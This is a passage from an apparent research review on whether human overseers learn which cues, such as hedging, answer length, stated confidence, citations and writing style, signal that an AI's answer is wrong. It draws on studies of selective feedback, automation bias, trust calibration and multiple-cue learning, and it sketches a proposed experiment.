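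Memory may add to the problem. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments by Estes, who used simulated opinion polls and found that people remembered outcomes as counts, not rates. To turn a count into a rate, people must also pay attention to the times when the event didn't happen. An overseer might remember 10 hedged answers that were wrong and forget 30 that were right.

People fill in the outcomes they don't see, though. In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues found that people partly reconstructed what they learned from a simple decision task, using their general knowledge of the task as well as the outcomes they had seen. For example, a manager might remember a rejected applicant as a failure because the manager expected one. Participants who learned from selective and biased feedback did not make worse decisions as a result, contrary to the usual worry.

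This is good evidence that selective feedback isn't always harmful. But filling in missing feedback works only as well as the overseer's expectations are accurate. An overseer who assumes that unhedged answers are right will fill in 160 answers as right in every row of the table. About 10 of them will be wrong if hedging is a sign of error, and about 80 if it is a sign of accuracy.

Overseers can also create a false pattern by checking some answers more closely than others. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives them better service. If better service earns bigger tips, his predictions will seem accurate even if he can't tell who tips well. The same could happen to someone overseeing an AI whose hedged and unhedged answers are both wrong 10% of the time. An overseer who reads the hedged answers slowly and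 skims the others might catch 80% of the errors in the hedged answers but only 30% in the unhedged ones. The overseer would then find errors in 8% of hedged answers and 3% of unhedged ones, so hedging would seem to nearly triple the risk of error.

Unjustified distrust can be particularly hard to unlearn. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) discusses the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option after a bad experience and so never find out whether they were unlucky. An overseer who finds one made-up court ruling and then rejects every answer that cites a ruling will never learn how many of those answers were sound. Overseers are more likely to correct unjustified trust, because accepting a wrong answer sometimes causes trouble that people notice.

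The waiter could test his predictions by giving good service to some customers who look stingy and poor service to some who look generous. If his predictions were right, he would lose tips. An overseer faces the same trade-off, because every check on an answer that looks fine leaves a suspicious one unchecked.

### Rare errors

An overseer who avoids selective feedback by checking answers at random still needs to check a lot of them. Imagine an ideal statistician who records whether each checked answer was hedged and whether it was wrong, then compares the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers. The number of checks needed is approximately

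N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁)/h + p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − h)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₁ is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, p₀ is the share of unhedged answers that are wrong, and h is the share of all answers that are hedged. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference where there is none to 5% (in a two-sided test), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The part in square brackets measures how much luck affects the comparison. It grows when hedged answers are scarce.

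In the data of Sadi and colleagues, 44% of answers were wrong. The error rate was 0.640 among hedged answers (p₁) and 0.402 among the rest (p₀), and the models hedged a share h of about 0.171 of their answers. With these values, the formula gives about 225 checks. If the models hedged the same shares of their wrong and right answers but erred only 5% of the time, p₁ would be 0.105, p₀ would be 0.043 and h would be 0.118, and the formula would give about 1,700 checks.

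The second figure depends heavily on the choice of test. This formula estimates the effect of luck separately for hedged and unhedged answers. A common alternative estimates it from all the answers together, and needs about 240 checks at the 44% error rate and 1,140 at the 5% rate. With either test, detecting the cue takes several times as many checks at the lower error rate. At 40 random checks a day, 1,140 to 1,700 checks would take about six to nine working weeks.

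Hedged answers are scarce in a random sample, so the statistician can do much better by splitting the checks evenly between hedged and unhedged answers. At the 5% error rate, about 550 checks are then enough for either test, which takes less than three working weeks. A queue of 200 answers would contain about 24 hedged ones, so the overseer could check 20 hedged and 20 unhedged answers each day. That would catch about 3 errors a day, nearly as many as checking every hedged answer first and more than the 2 from checking at random. For a cue as weak as hedging, an overseer therefore gives up much less than the waiter by running the experiment.

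Few overseers keep records like these, and those who rely on memory will probably need more cases. Overseers may also watch several features at once. If an overseer applied the same 5% standard to four independent features unrelated to error, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one appeared to matter.

Rare errors are also easier to overlook. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching cluttered pictures missed about 7% of the target objects when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1 picture in 100 did. Reading an AI's answer is a different task, so these figures may not carry over. But if overseers also miss more errors when errors are rare, they will remember the wrong answers they missed as right ones, and the cues that came with those answers will look safer than they are.

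### Falling attention

How many checks an overseer makes can depend on how reliable the AI seems. In a 2010 review of research on this problem, Parasuraman and Manzey discussed complacency, in which people don't monitor an automated system closely enough, and automation bias, in which people follow an automated aid instead of checking the evidence themselves. They explained both in terms of attention. People with several tasks tend to give less attention to one that a trusted machine seems to be handling well.

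Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, cites their review for the finding that people monitor an aid less once it has proved reliable, and builds a mathematical model of what this does to learning. In the model, a person's estimate of an AI's reliability is

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + m) / (κ + n)

where n is the number of the AI's verdicts the person has seen, m is how many of them proved right, and κ is how many verdicts the stated figure is worth to the person. The probability that the person checks the next verdict falls as this estimate rises, unless the task can't be done without checking.

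Trattner's model assumes that the person gets a correct explanation after every verdict, so m is accurate. Without that feedback, the same formula can give a wrong estimate. For example, suppose an overseer hears that an AI is 90% reliable and gives this claim the weight of 20 answers. The next 100 answers include 10 wrong ones. With full feedback, the estimate stays at (18 + 90)/120, or 90%. If the overseer notices only 2 of the errors and counts everything else as right, the estimate rises to (18 + 98)/120, or about 97%. The overseer then checks less, notices fewer errors and becomes still more confident.

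Trattner tested the model only in simulations, so we don't know how strong this loop is in practice. Checking can also decline because of workload, not just trust. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, the share of code changes that a human reviewed fell as the number of changes outgrew the number of reviewers.

Experiments show that people often fail to check AI advice even when checking is easy. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have a tempting wrong answer. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, give a well-known example in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer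 is 5 cents. About half the students at top American universities get it wrong, although adding the two prices would reveal the mistake.

In Shaw and Nave's study, some participants worked alone and others could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), participants didn't know that the researchers had programmed the chatbot to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. People who consulted the chatbot were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people who worked alone when it was right, and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

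Those figures come from the first of three experiments, which together had 1,372 participants. Shaw and Nave found that time pressure and incentives changed how well people did overall, but wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless. People were more likely to adopt AI's answers with little scrutiny if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less, or scored lower on reasoning ability.

These results also suggest why experience might not end the habit. If the gain and the loss stayed the same whatever the chatbot's accuracy, following it would improve users' accuracy on average as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time (15 divided by 40). With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, users would be about 23 points more accurate on average than people working alone, and someone who notices only that their work has improved has no reason to check more.

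AI advice may also remove the doubt that would otherwise lead people to look up an answer and find out whether the AI was right. In the third experiment of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice declined to answer 30 percentage points less often when nothing was at stake. Stakes made no detectable difference to this effect. Accuracy also fell, by about 17 points without stakes and 11 points with them.

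### Substitutes for the truth

When overseers don't find out whether an AI was right, they may judge it by whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback Is Limited*, found that participants who had no information about a model's performance relied on it more if it had agreed with them on the cases they felt sure about.

Agreement is a sensible guide for someone who knows the subject. If a question has two possible answers, and the person and the AI make mistakes independently of each other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

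agreement = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

where a is the AI's accuracy and p is the person's. The table compares a good AI with a mediocre one.

| Person's own accuracy | Agreement with an AI that is right 95% of the time | Agreement with an AI that is right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 70% |
| 60% | 59% | 55% |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% |

A person who is usually right will notice that the good AI agrees with them more often. Someone who is right 60% of the time sees a difference of only 4 percentage points, and someone who is guessing sees none. Participants in Lu and Yin's experiments at least looked at the cases they were sure about, which were probably the ones they knew best.

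If a person and an AI share misconceptions, judging the AI's answers by whether one agrees with them can lead the person to trust its mistakes more than its correct answers. In a study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, a fictional assistant called Theta answered questions that most people get wrong. When Theta gave only its answers, participants agreed with its mistakes more often than with its correct answers.

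Satisfaction is also a poor guide to accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between cars using either an AI search tool or an ordinary one. People reported a more satisfying experience with the AI tool even when their decisions were less accurate. Blanchard and colleagues also note that explanations made people rate answers more highly and ask fewer of the follow-up questions that could have exposed an error.

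Overseers can find out whether an AI's answer is true by checking its cited sources, but people seldom do. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants looked at citations in about 10% of cases. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment, participants opened sources in about a quarter of cases. Professionals who are responsible for the result may check sources more often, but neither experiment tested them.

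Opening a source also doesn't guarantee that a person finds the error. Blanchard and colleagues found that when Theta was wrong, most participants who had opened a source still failed to give the right answer. If they left convinced that Theta was right, they learned something false about it from the check.

Researchers know little about how often people check AI answers. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies relevant to the AI advisers that organizations offer to customers, patients, students and employees. By their classification, all 18 examined whether people relied on the AI's answers, but only six examined whether people verified them and only two whether people became suspicious. Many researchers inferred suspicion or checking from a drop in reliance. None of the studies compared different kinds of content, so it is unknown whether people check, say, numbers and policy terms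 more carefully than other claims.

### Kind and wicked environments

A physician in a New York hospital in the early 20th century was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues before each prediction and was always right, because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next. Hogarth and colleagues use the story to introduce what they call wicked learning environments.

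In their framework, people learn in one setting and apply what they learned in another. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random noise, and wicked if it differs systematically. An overseer who checks only hedged answers is in a wicked environment because they have no data on the unhedged ones. An overseer who reads hedged answers more closely is also in one, because their own behaviour distorts the outcomes, as the physician's did. More experience can overcome random noise, but it might not help with a systematic mismatch.

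Even in a kind environment, an overseer won't learn much if the cues are weak. One who kept perfect records of random checks, for example, would learn only that hedging is a slightly useful sign of error. Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition requires both an environment with valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them.

Nurses in newborn intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could recognize life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though they couldn't at first explain how. Interviews about particular cases revealed the signs they were using, some of which were new to the medical literature. But stock traders probably can't meet the first condition, because a stock's price already reflects any public information that would help predict it.

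Reviewing AI-written code with automated tests might meet both conditions. The tests can run on every change, so they don't depend on the reviewer's choice of what to check, and they often report within minutes. But they detect only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for. To learn from the results, reviewers would also have to guess before seeing them, so that they could compare their judgment with the outcome, as laboratory participants do on every trial.

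Maths problems with known answers are even more promising, because the answers are easy to check and output length predicted error well in Althoubi's study. An overseer could plausibly learn that cue by judging each answer before seeing the solution.

In legal research, an overseer can quickly find out whether a cited court ruling exists and, with more work, whether it supports the claim. But the overseer may not learn for months whether the advice based on it was good, and a client can win or lose for reasons unrelated to the advice.

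Open-ended advice, such as how to handle a conflict at work, probably fails both conditions. The person who asked may not follow the advice or report what happened, and nobody can see how things would have gone with different advice. There is also no agreed right answer, so it's hard to say which surface cues would be valid.

An overseer who handles several of these tasks may be skilled at one and not at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors, for example, may judge figures such as unpaid customer bills well but do much worse with signs of fraud. Overseers can't use their own confidence to judge where their skill ends, because a mistaken intuition can feel as convincing as a sound one.

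## Do people learn from experience when an AI is wrong?

An overseer who learns that an AI gets 10% of its answers wrong can expect about 20 errors in a queue of 200, but doesn't know where they are. The error rate helps the overseer decide whether to use the AI and how many answers to check. To decide which answers to check, the overseer has to know how wrong answers differ from right ones. Experience could teach overseers the error rate without teaching them these differences, or the reverse.

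Most experiments on repeated AI advice measure what people learn about overall reliability. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), for example, 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each recommendation, they decided whether to rely on it, found out whether it was right, and reported how likely they thought the AI was to be right in future. These reports can show whether someone's general opinion of an AI changes with its record, but not whether the person has noticed that, say, its longer answers are wrong more often.

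### Learning how reliable an AI is

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how an adviser's record affects people's reliance on it. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model (GPT-4.5, or GPT-5 in the last experiment) told to argue as persuasively as it could for an answer the researchers had assigned.

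The first four conversations established the track record of the adviser, a language model. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed one in two and an unhelpful one in none. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often participants then switched to the adviser's answer.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Right answers shown after each conversation? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
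|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Participant was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Participant was sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Participant was sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Participant was sure, and right half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

With feedback, people followed an adviser with a bad record less often. Without it, the record had no detectable effect, and the gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could easily be due to chance. That experiment is the best evidence that feedback caused the difference, because its 420 participants were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not.

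Even with feedback, people learned less than the evidence justified. In the first experiment, 61% of participants followed an adviser's advice after seeing it make four errors in a row, which an adviser that is right 90% of the time would do only once in 10,000 times. Jones and colleagues estimated that only about 40% of people as unsure as these participants would have changed their minds by chance. The same participants rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so their opinion of it had fallen further than their reliance on it. They had no financial incentive to answer correctly, which may have made them more willing to follow advice.

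People mostly learned by losing trust. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the language model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, so there was little room for a good record to raise that figure. Human advisers persuaded 50% at first, and their record made no detectable difference later.

Learning that an adviser is reliable can also make its errors more harmful. In the third experiment, anyone who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question gave up a right answer for a wrong one. When the adviser had a perfect record up to that point, 67% of participants who had received feedback switched, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. Those who received feedback had correctly learned that the adviser was usually right, but not how to recognise when it was wrong.

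Where people did learn, they relied on the adviser's record rather than the wording of its answers. Some participants in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. With feedback, 25% followed the hint after a perfect record and 6% after a record of errors. The effect of the record was not detectably smaller than in the conversations.

Most participants couldn't have learned how the wording of right and wrong arguments differs, because their adviser had been right all four times or wrong all four times. Only those with mixed advisers saw both kinds, two of each. Yet when the language models argued for false answers, their odds of using mathematics were 0.38 times as high as when they argued for true ones. They also appealed less often to general principles and more often acknowledged the participant's point of view. People might learn to use such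 differences over more conversations, but five were too few to find out.

People sometimes resisted false arguments without any feedback. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, advisers persuaded participants in 81% of disagreements when the advisers were right and 48% when they were wrong. But participants who had heard only false arguments were no warier by the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude the adviser was unreliable.

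Jones and colleagues' result conflicts with two earlier studies they discuss, in which people learned without feedback how good human advisers were. In one, people seemed to judge advisers by whether the advisers confidently agreed with them. Jones and colleagues removed that clue by having every adviser agree with the participant in two of the first four conversations, regardless of the adviser's record. An overseer who knows the subject may therefore learn more from disagreements than these participants could.

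People can learn from feedback even when it is only a total score. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they and a partner, either an AI or another person, had got right. People who then saw the true scores made most of their adjustments within four to six sets. But they kept some of their initial bias, still rating a highly accurate AI about 0.6 questions per set above people with similar scores.

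Without feedback, people's reliance on an AI seems to change little with experience, and they don't always start out relying on it too much. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people viewed 160 photographs and judged how likely the person in each was to be over 21, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. They never learned the true ages during the task. The AI was right 76% of the time, while participants were right 62% of the time before its advice and 66% after it. Participants' accuracy showed no clear trend over the 160 rounds, either before or after the advice.

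These participants relied on the AI too little, since anyone who followed every recommendation would have been right 76% of the time. Afterwards they estimated the AI's accuracy at 67% to 68% on average, and the half who had read the true figure at the start were hardly closer than the rest. The form of the advice may explain why Jones and colleagues found that people relied on AI too much. Kovach and colleagues' AI gave a one-line verdict, and in Jones and colleagues' third experiment one-line hints persuaded only 17% of participants, compared with 42% for conversations.

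Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, also found no steady improvement with experience. They asked 418 people in the UK to rate an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI, but the participants never saw the true diagnosis. Their ratings did not appear to move closer to the AI's real performance over the 15 cases.

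This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The statistical models that compared ratings with performance over time did not fit reliably, so Ventura and colleagues reported only how trust changed. Participants also had little to learn from, because they got no feedback on which assessments were wrong.

### Learning where an AI goes wrong

An error boundary is the line between the cases an AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. If an AI that sorts coloured shapes misjudges every blue square, its error boundary separates the blue squares from all the other shapes. A person who knows this can overrule the AI on blue squares and trust it on everything else.

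In *Beyond Accuracy*, an early experiment, Bansal and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn where an AI fails by having participants classify shapes with an AI's help. According to Kelly and colleagues, participants did learn this, but less well as the boundary between the AI's successes and failures became more complex and more random.

When an AI's error pattern is more complex, people see fewer errors and have more possible explanations to choose from. Suppose every object has one of two colours, one of two shapes and one of two sizes, with every combination equally common. If the AI errs on all blue objects, a person who sees 40 objects will see about 20 errors. If it errs only on blue squares, they will see about 10, and if it errs only on small blue squares, about 5. There are 6 possible rules that mention a single feature, such as "blue", but another 12 that combine two features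 and 8 that combine all three.

Randomness is a different problem, because if the AI misjudges only some blue squares, each one it gets right looks like evidence against the correct rule. Hedging is a simple cue to error but a very random one. In Sadi and colleagues' data, many hedged answers were right and many unhedged answers were wrong.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's reliance on an AI depends on which tasks it fails. The researchers showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents.

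Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. If people had expected the tool to fail as often on the new diagrams, the chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one failure and only 25 after five, so they reacted in the right direction but by much less than the evidence suggested. (The participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so they may have expected different results.)

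Failures on simple diagrams didn't lower bids detectably more than failures on complex ones (23 cents compared with 25). This was surprising because two earlier studies had found that people think worse of an AI's accuracy when it fails at something easy. Some of that reaction appeared in a questionnaire, where failures on simple diagrams did more to lower how useful people expected AI to be. We can't tell from average bids whether people learned to avoid the tool for the particular diagrams it got wrong. Anthis and colleagues call for experiments that vary how easy the pattern of errors is to learn.

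There is more direct evidence that people can learn which outputs are suspect. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a question-answering system relied on machine translations, and participants could request a new translation when they expected the current one to cause a failure. As the experiment went on, they earned more and came closer to requesting one only when needed. They had evidently learned something about individual translations, but these scores don't show whether they were reacting to how a translation looked or what it meant.

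People also form beliefs about which advice to trust when they get no feedback. In Kovach and colleagues' study, the AI's "under 21" recommendations were right 80% of the time and its "over 21" recommendations 73% of the time. After 160 photographs, participants still believed the "over 21" recommendations were more reliable. Those who knew nothing about the AI guessed 58% for "under 21" and 65% for "over 21", and those who had received its accuracy figures guessed 62% and 71%.

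### Learning what an AI's confidence means

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, measured how feedback changes the weight people give to an AI's stated confidence. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. They then saw which colour the AI judged most numerous, along with its confidence as a percentage, and said whether they thought the AI was right. They immediately got feedback on whether they had judged correctly. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful cue.

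The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each. In the standard group, its confidence was high when it was right and low when it was wrong. In two other groups, its confidence was always too high or always too low. In the reversed group, the AI was more confident when it was wrong.

| Group | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
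|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident AI | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident AI | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed confidence | 42% | 69% |

To describe what people had learned, Li and Steyvers fitted this equation to each person's judgments:

log odds that the AI is right = b + w × log odds of the AI's stated confidence

The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50%. Here b is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and w is the weight they give to its confidence. In lens model terms, w measures cue use. A version of the delta rule adjusts both numbers after each trial.

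On average, people began with a baseline trust, b, of about 0.60 and a weight on the AI's stated confidence, w, of about 0.69, so they gave an AI that claimed 80% confidence about an 83% chance of being right. In the reversed group, those who learned the pattern ended with an average w of −2.15. If b were zero, a person with that weight would give an AI making the same claim about a 5% chance of being right.

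But 44% of the reversed group did not learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Their average w ended at 0.01, so they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not started treating it as a bad one. Overseers may have the same difficulty with length, since people tend to trust long explanations even where long answers are more often wrong. If feedback changes how people use length as it changed how they used confidence here, some overseers may learn to ignore length but not to distrust long answers.

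The AI's confidence was an unusually good cue in this experiment, and someone who used it perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. If half the answers were wrong and the only cue was hedging, at the rates Sadi and colleagues found, someone who used it perfectly would be right only about 57% of the time. The experiment shows that people can change the weight they give to a cue within 50 trials, but a cue as weak as hedging would give them far less to learn from.

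Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used more realistic answers that expressed confidence in words. Participants saw questions about obscure capital cities, with answers from an AI called Marvin that began with phrases such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's". They could rely on Marvin, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or look the answer up for no points. The game lasted 50 rounds, with feedback after each, and 25 people played each version.

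In one version of the game, the AI used confident phrases when it was right and hedged when it was wrong. Another version was the same except that the AI gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Players of that version scored lower, and their scores were still lower in the last 30 rounds, after the wording had become reliable again.

Most players probably had little to learn about hedging. In a separate group that saw only the opening words of each answer and received no feedback, people relied on nearly 90% of the confident openings and looked up about 90% of the hedged ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how exceptions disturb a rule people already follow than of how they learn one. Zhou and colleagues also measured points rather than how much weight players gave each cue, so the lower scores could mean that players gave less weight to Marvin's wording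 or that they trusted Marvin less overall. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove people who weren't trying, which may also have removed some who tried and didn't learn.

### Learning to read style

Telling AI writing from human writing is a different task from spotting false answers, but it also requires people to judge by style. They bring firm and often mistaken ideas to it. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 native Czech speakers read pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Each judged 17 scored pairs. A randomly chosen group saw the right answer after every pair, and the others saw only their overall result at the end.

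The group with feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time and the group without it 55.4%. Only the group with feedback improved as it went along, although nobody told its members what to look for. Their odds of a correct choice rose by about 5% with each pair. At that rate, a 55% chance of being right would rise to about 67% over ten pairs.

Feedback also made high confidence a better sign of accuracy. Both groups were about equally confident on average. Without feedback, people were least accurate when they felt most certain, and they were right less than half the time at the top of the seven-point confidence scale. With feedback, the most confident judgments were much more accurate. A few people without feedback were wrong on most pairs, as if they were consistently following a bad rule, but no such cluster appeared in the group with feedback.

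Participants tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one, which was a bad rule. Before each choice, they said which passage was easier to read, and they picked the AI's about 70% of the time. Someone who always followed the rule would have been right only about 30% of the time.

Milička and colleagues estimated how strongly people relied on readability. Without feedback, the odds of a correct choice were 7.9 times as high when participants found the human passage more readable as when they found the AI passage more readable. With feedback, they were 3.4 times as high. The standard errors suggest that the difference between the groups is unlikely to be chance, so this is good evidence that feedback made people rely less on a misleading surface cue.

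But feedback did not reverse how participants used readability. If they had always chosen the less readable passage as the human one, they would have been right about 70% of the time, more often than the feedback group was on average. It seems easier to trust a misleading cue less than to use it in the opposite direction, as with the people in Li and Steyvers's reversed group who never learned the pattern. Seventeen pairs may also have been too few for participants to learn to do this. The researchers asked about readability on every trial, which may have made people think about it more than they otherwise would.

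The evidence on other stylistic cues is less clear. Without feedback, people did better when the AI's passage matched their stereotypes of AI writing, for example when it was more static or more formal than the human one. These effects mostly disappeared in the group with feedback. The researchers think feedback corrected the stereotypes, but at least for the static style, the difference between the groups is small enough to be chance.

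In both groups, people who often used language models were no better at the task than people who rarely did. Frequent users see a lot of AI writing, but they seldom have to guess who wrote a text and then find out whether they were right.

### The missing experiment

No one seems to have run the experiment that would settle whether people learn which cues predict AI error. It would have people judge AI answers that vary in hedging, length, fluency and citations, tell them after each judgment whether the answer was wrong, and measure how the weight they give each cue changes. Li and Steyvers measured weights, but only for a percentage shown on a screen. Zhou and colleagues varied the wording but measured only scores. Milička and colleagues used texts that differed in style, but asked people who had written them.

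A researcher could use AI answers to questions too obscure for participants to judge on content, as Zhou and colleagues did, and write several versions of each answer that differ only in surface cues. The researcher could then set how well each cue predicts error by choosing which versions to show. The most informative settings would contradict some of people's habits and confirm others.

| Cue | How people tend to read it | What it would mean in the experiment | What learning would look like |
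|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Sign of error | Sign of error | Its weight moves towards the best value |
| Length | Sign of accuracy | Sign of error | Its weight changes direction |
| Number of citations | Sign of accuracy | Nothing | Its weight falls to zero |

Fluency would take more work to vary, because AI systems write almost everything smoothly. The researcher would have to make some answers less fluent without changing what they claim.

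Participants would rate how likely each answer was to be wrong, on a scale from 0 to 100. One group would get feedback after every rating. Another would rate the same answers without feedback, because practice alone can make people more consistent. A third group could get feedback only on answers it chose to check, as overseers do at work.

Before and after this training, everyone would rate a separate set of answers without feedback. The cues in these answers would vary independently, so that the researcher could tell which ones a person was responding to. A regression on each set of ratings would estimate how much weight the person gave each cue, and the main result would be how much more these weights changed in the groups trained with feedback.

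The training would have to be long enough for people to detect a weak cue. If hedging predicts error as weakly as Sadi and colleagues found, even someone who kept perfect records would need to see more than 200 answers to detect the link. If half the answers were wrong, showing hedged answers more often, so that they made up half of the total, would reduce this to about 135. Li and Steyvers used 50 rounds, as did Zhou and colleagues. That would be too few, and a failure to learn in so short an experiment would be little evidence that people can't learn the cue.

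For the same reason, the researcher should train some participants with much stronger cues, such as hedges that appear in 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Someone keeping a tally could detect that pattern in about 15 answers. If people learned the strong cues but not the realistic ones, the main obstacle would be that real cues are weak. If they learned neither, the problem would be how people learn from feedback about AI answers.

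The experiment would also need more people than Zhou and colleagues' 25 per version. Suppose each test contains 40 answers, half of them hedged, and one person's ratings of similar answers typically vary by 20 points. The measured change in how much weight that person gives hedging would then have a standard error of about 9 points. If the true changes also varied between people by about 6 points, detecting an average difference of 4 points between two groups would take about 115 people in each.

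A drawback of specially written versions is that they separate cues that occur together in real answers. A longer answer usually contains more hedges and citations, and a person who has learned about each cue separately may not know how to interpret the combination. A final test with unedited answers would show whether the new weights help people find errors in what AI systems actually write.

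## Does it help to tell overseers which cues matter?

Overseers need feedback on hundreds of answers to learn a cue as weak as hedging, and some people never learn a cue that contradicts their habits. But a developer or employer may already have checked thousands of the AI's answers, and could tell overseers how the wrong ones differed from the right ones. This would be task information, as opposed to cognitive feedback about how much weight overseers give each cue.

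How much overseers could gain depends on the cue. People already suspect hedged answers, so telling them to would change little. But they tend to trust longer answers, which are more often wrong, at least on short factual questions. One sentence of instruction could correct that habit, if overseers acted on it.

### Experiments that state the validities

Holzworth summarizes two early tests of task information. In the first, Newton (1965) had people predict students' grade averages from four cues. Five groups learned how well their predictions correlated with the actual averages. Most of these groups also learned the cues' validities (how well each cue predicted the averages), how much weight they themselves had given each cue, or both. Accuracy clearly improved in the three groups that received the validities.

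In the second, Todd and Hammond (1965) gave 72 undergraduates cards showing a circle with a line across it and a pointer on its edge, and asked them to estimate a number on the back. The size of the circle and the positions of the line and pointer were imperfect cues to the number. One group saw the right number after each estimate. Another saw how much weight they had given each cue compared with how well it predicted the number, and a third received both kinds of feedback. The comparison helped more than the right answers did, and people who received both did no better than those who received only the comparison.

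Todd and Hammond's comparison included the validities, so it can't show whether people benefited from seeing their own weights. Newton's results suggest that the validities mattered more. Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reached the same conclusion in their 1989 review, *Effects of Cognitive Feedback on Performance*. Someone who learns only that they give length a weight of 0.4 can't tell whether that is too much. Karelaia and Hogarth's later meta-analysis also favoured task information, though its estimate of the effect on achievement itself was too imprecise to detect one.

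These experiments involved predicting a number, but the same kind of help often failed when people had to choose between two outcomes. In *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972), 972 students predicted whether a left or a right arrow would appear. On each of 300 trials, they saw a square or a triangle drawn with vertical or horizontal bars, and then the correct arrow. Every 10 or 20 trials, many of them also saw a message for five seconds. Depending on the group, it gave their percentage correct, the validities of shape and bar direction, their own weights, or both validities and weights.

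None of the messages made the students more accurate. Castellan's summary describes all of them except the percentage correct as harmful, but the detailed results show no systematic difference in accuracy between the types of message.

One explanation is that people who are told shape has a validity of 0.6 can't tell from that which arrow goes with the square. When people predict a number, they can assume that a bigger circle means a bigger number, and will often be right. Three experiments in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009) support this explanation, because extra feedback did help people choose between two outcomes if it let them work out which way each cue pointed.

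Overseers who accept or reject answers need to know which choice a cue supports. If an employer tells them only that length is "a moderately valid cue", they have to guess whether longer answers are more or less likely to be wrong, and most people would guess incorrectly. An instruction such as "On short factual questions, check the longest answers first" avoids this problem.

The form of the information matters too. Castellan describes an experiment reported by Hammond in 1971 in which the cues had a curved relationship with the outcome. Participants did no better when given a number based on the correlation, but they improved when given graphs or verbal descriptions. If very short and very long AI answers were both suspect, a single number for how well length predicts error would be similarly unhelpful.

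### Describing where a model fails

In related work on AI, researchers have told people which kinds of cases a model gets wrong. They have mostly described the question or the item to be judged, not how the AI's answer looks.

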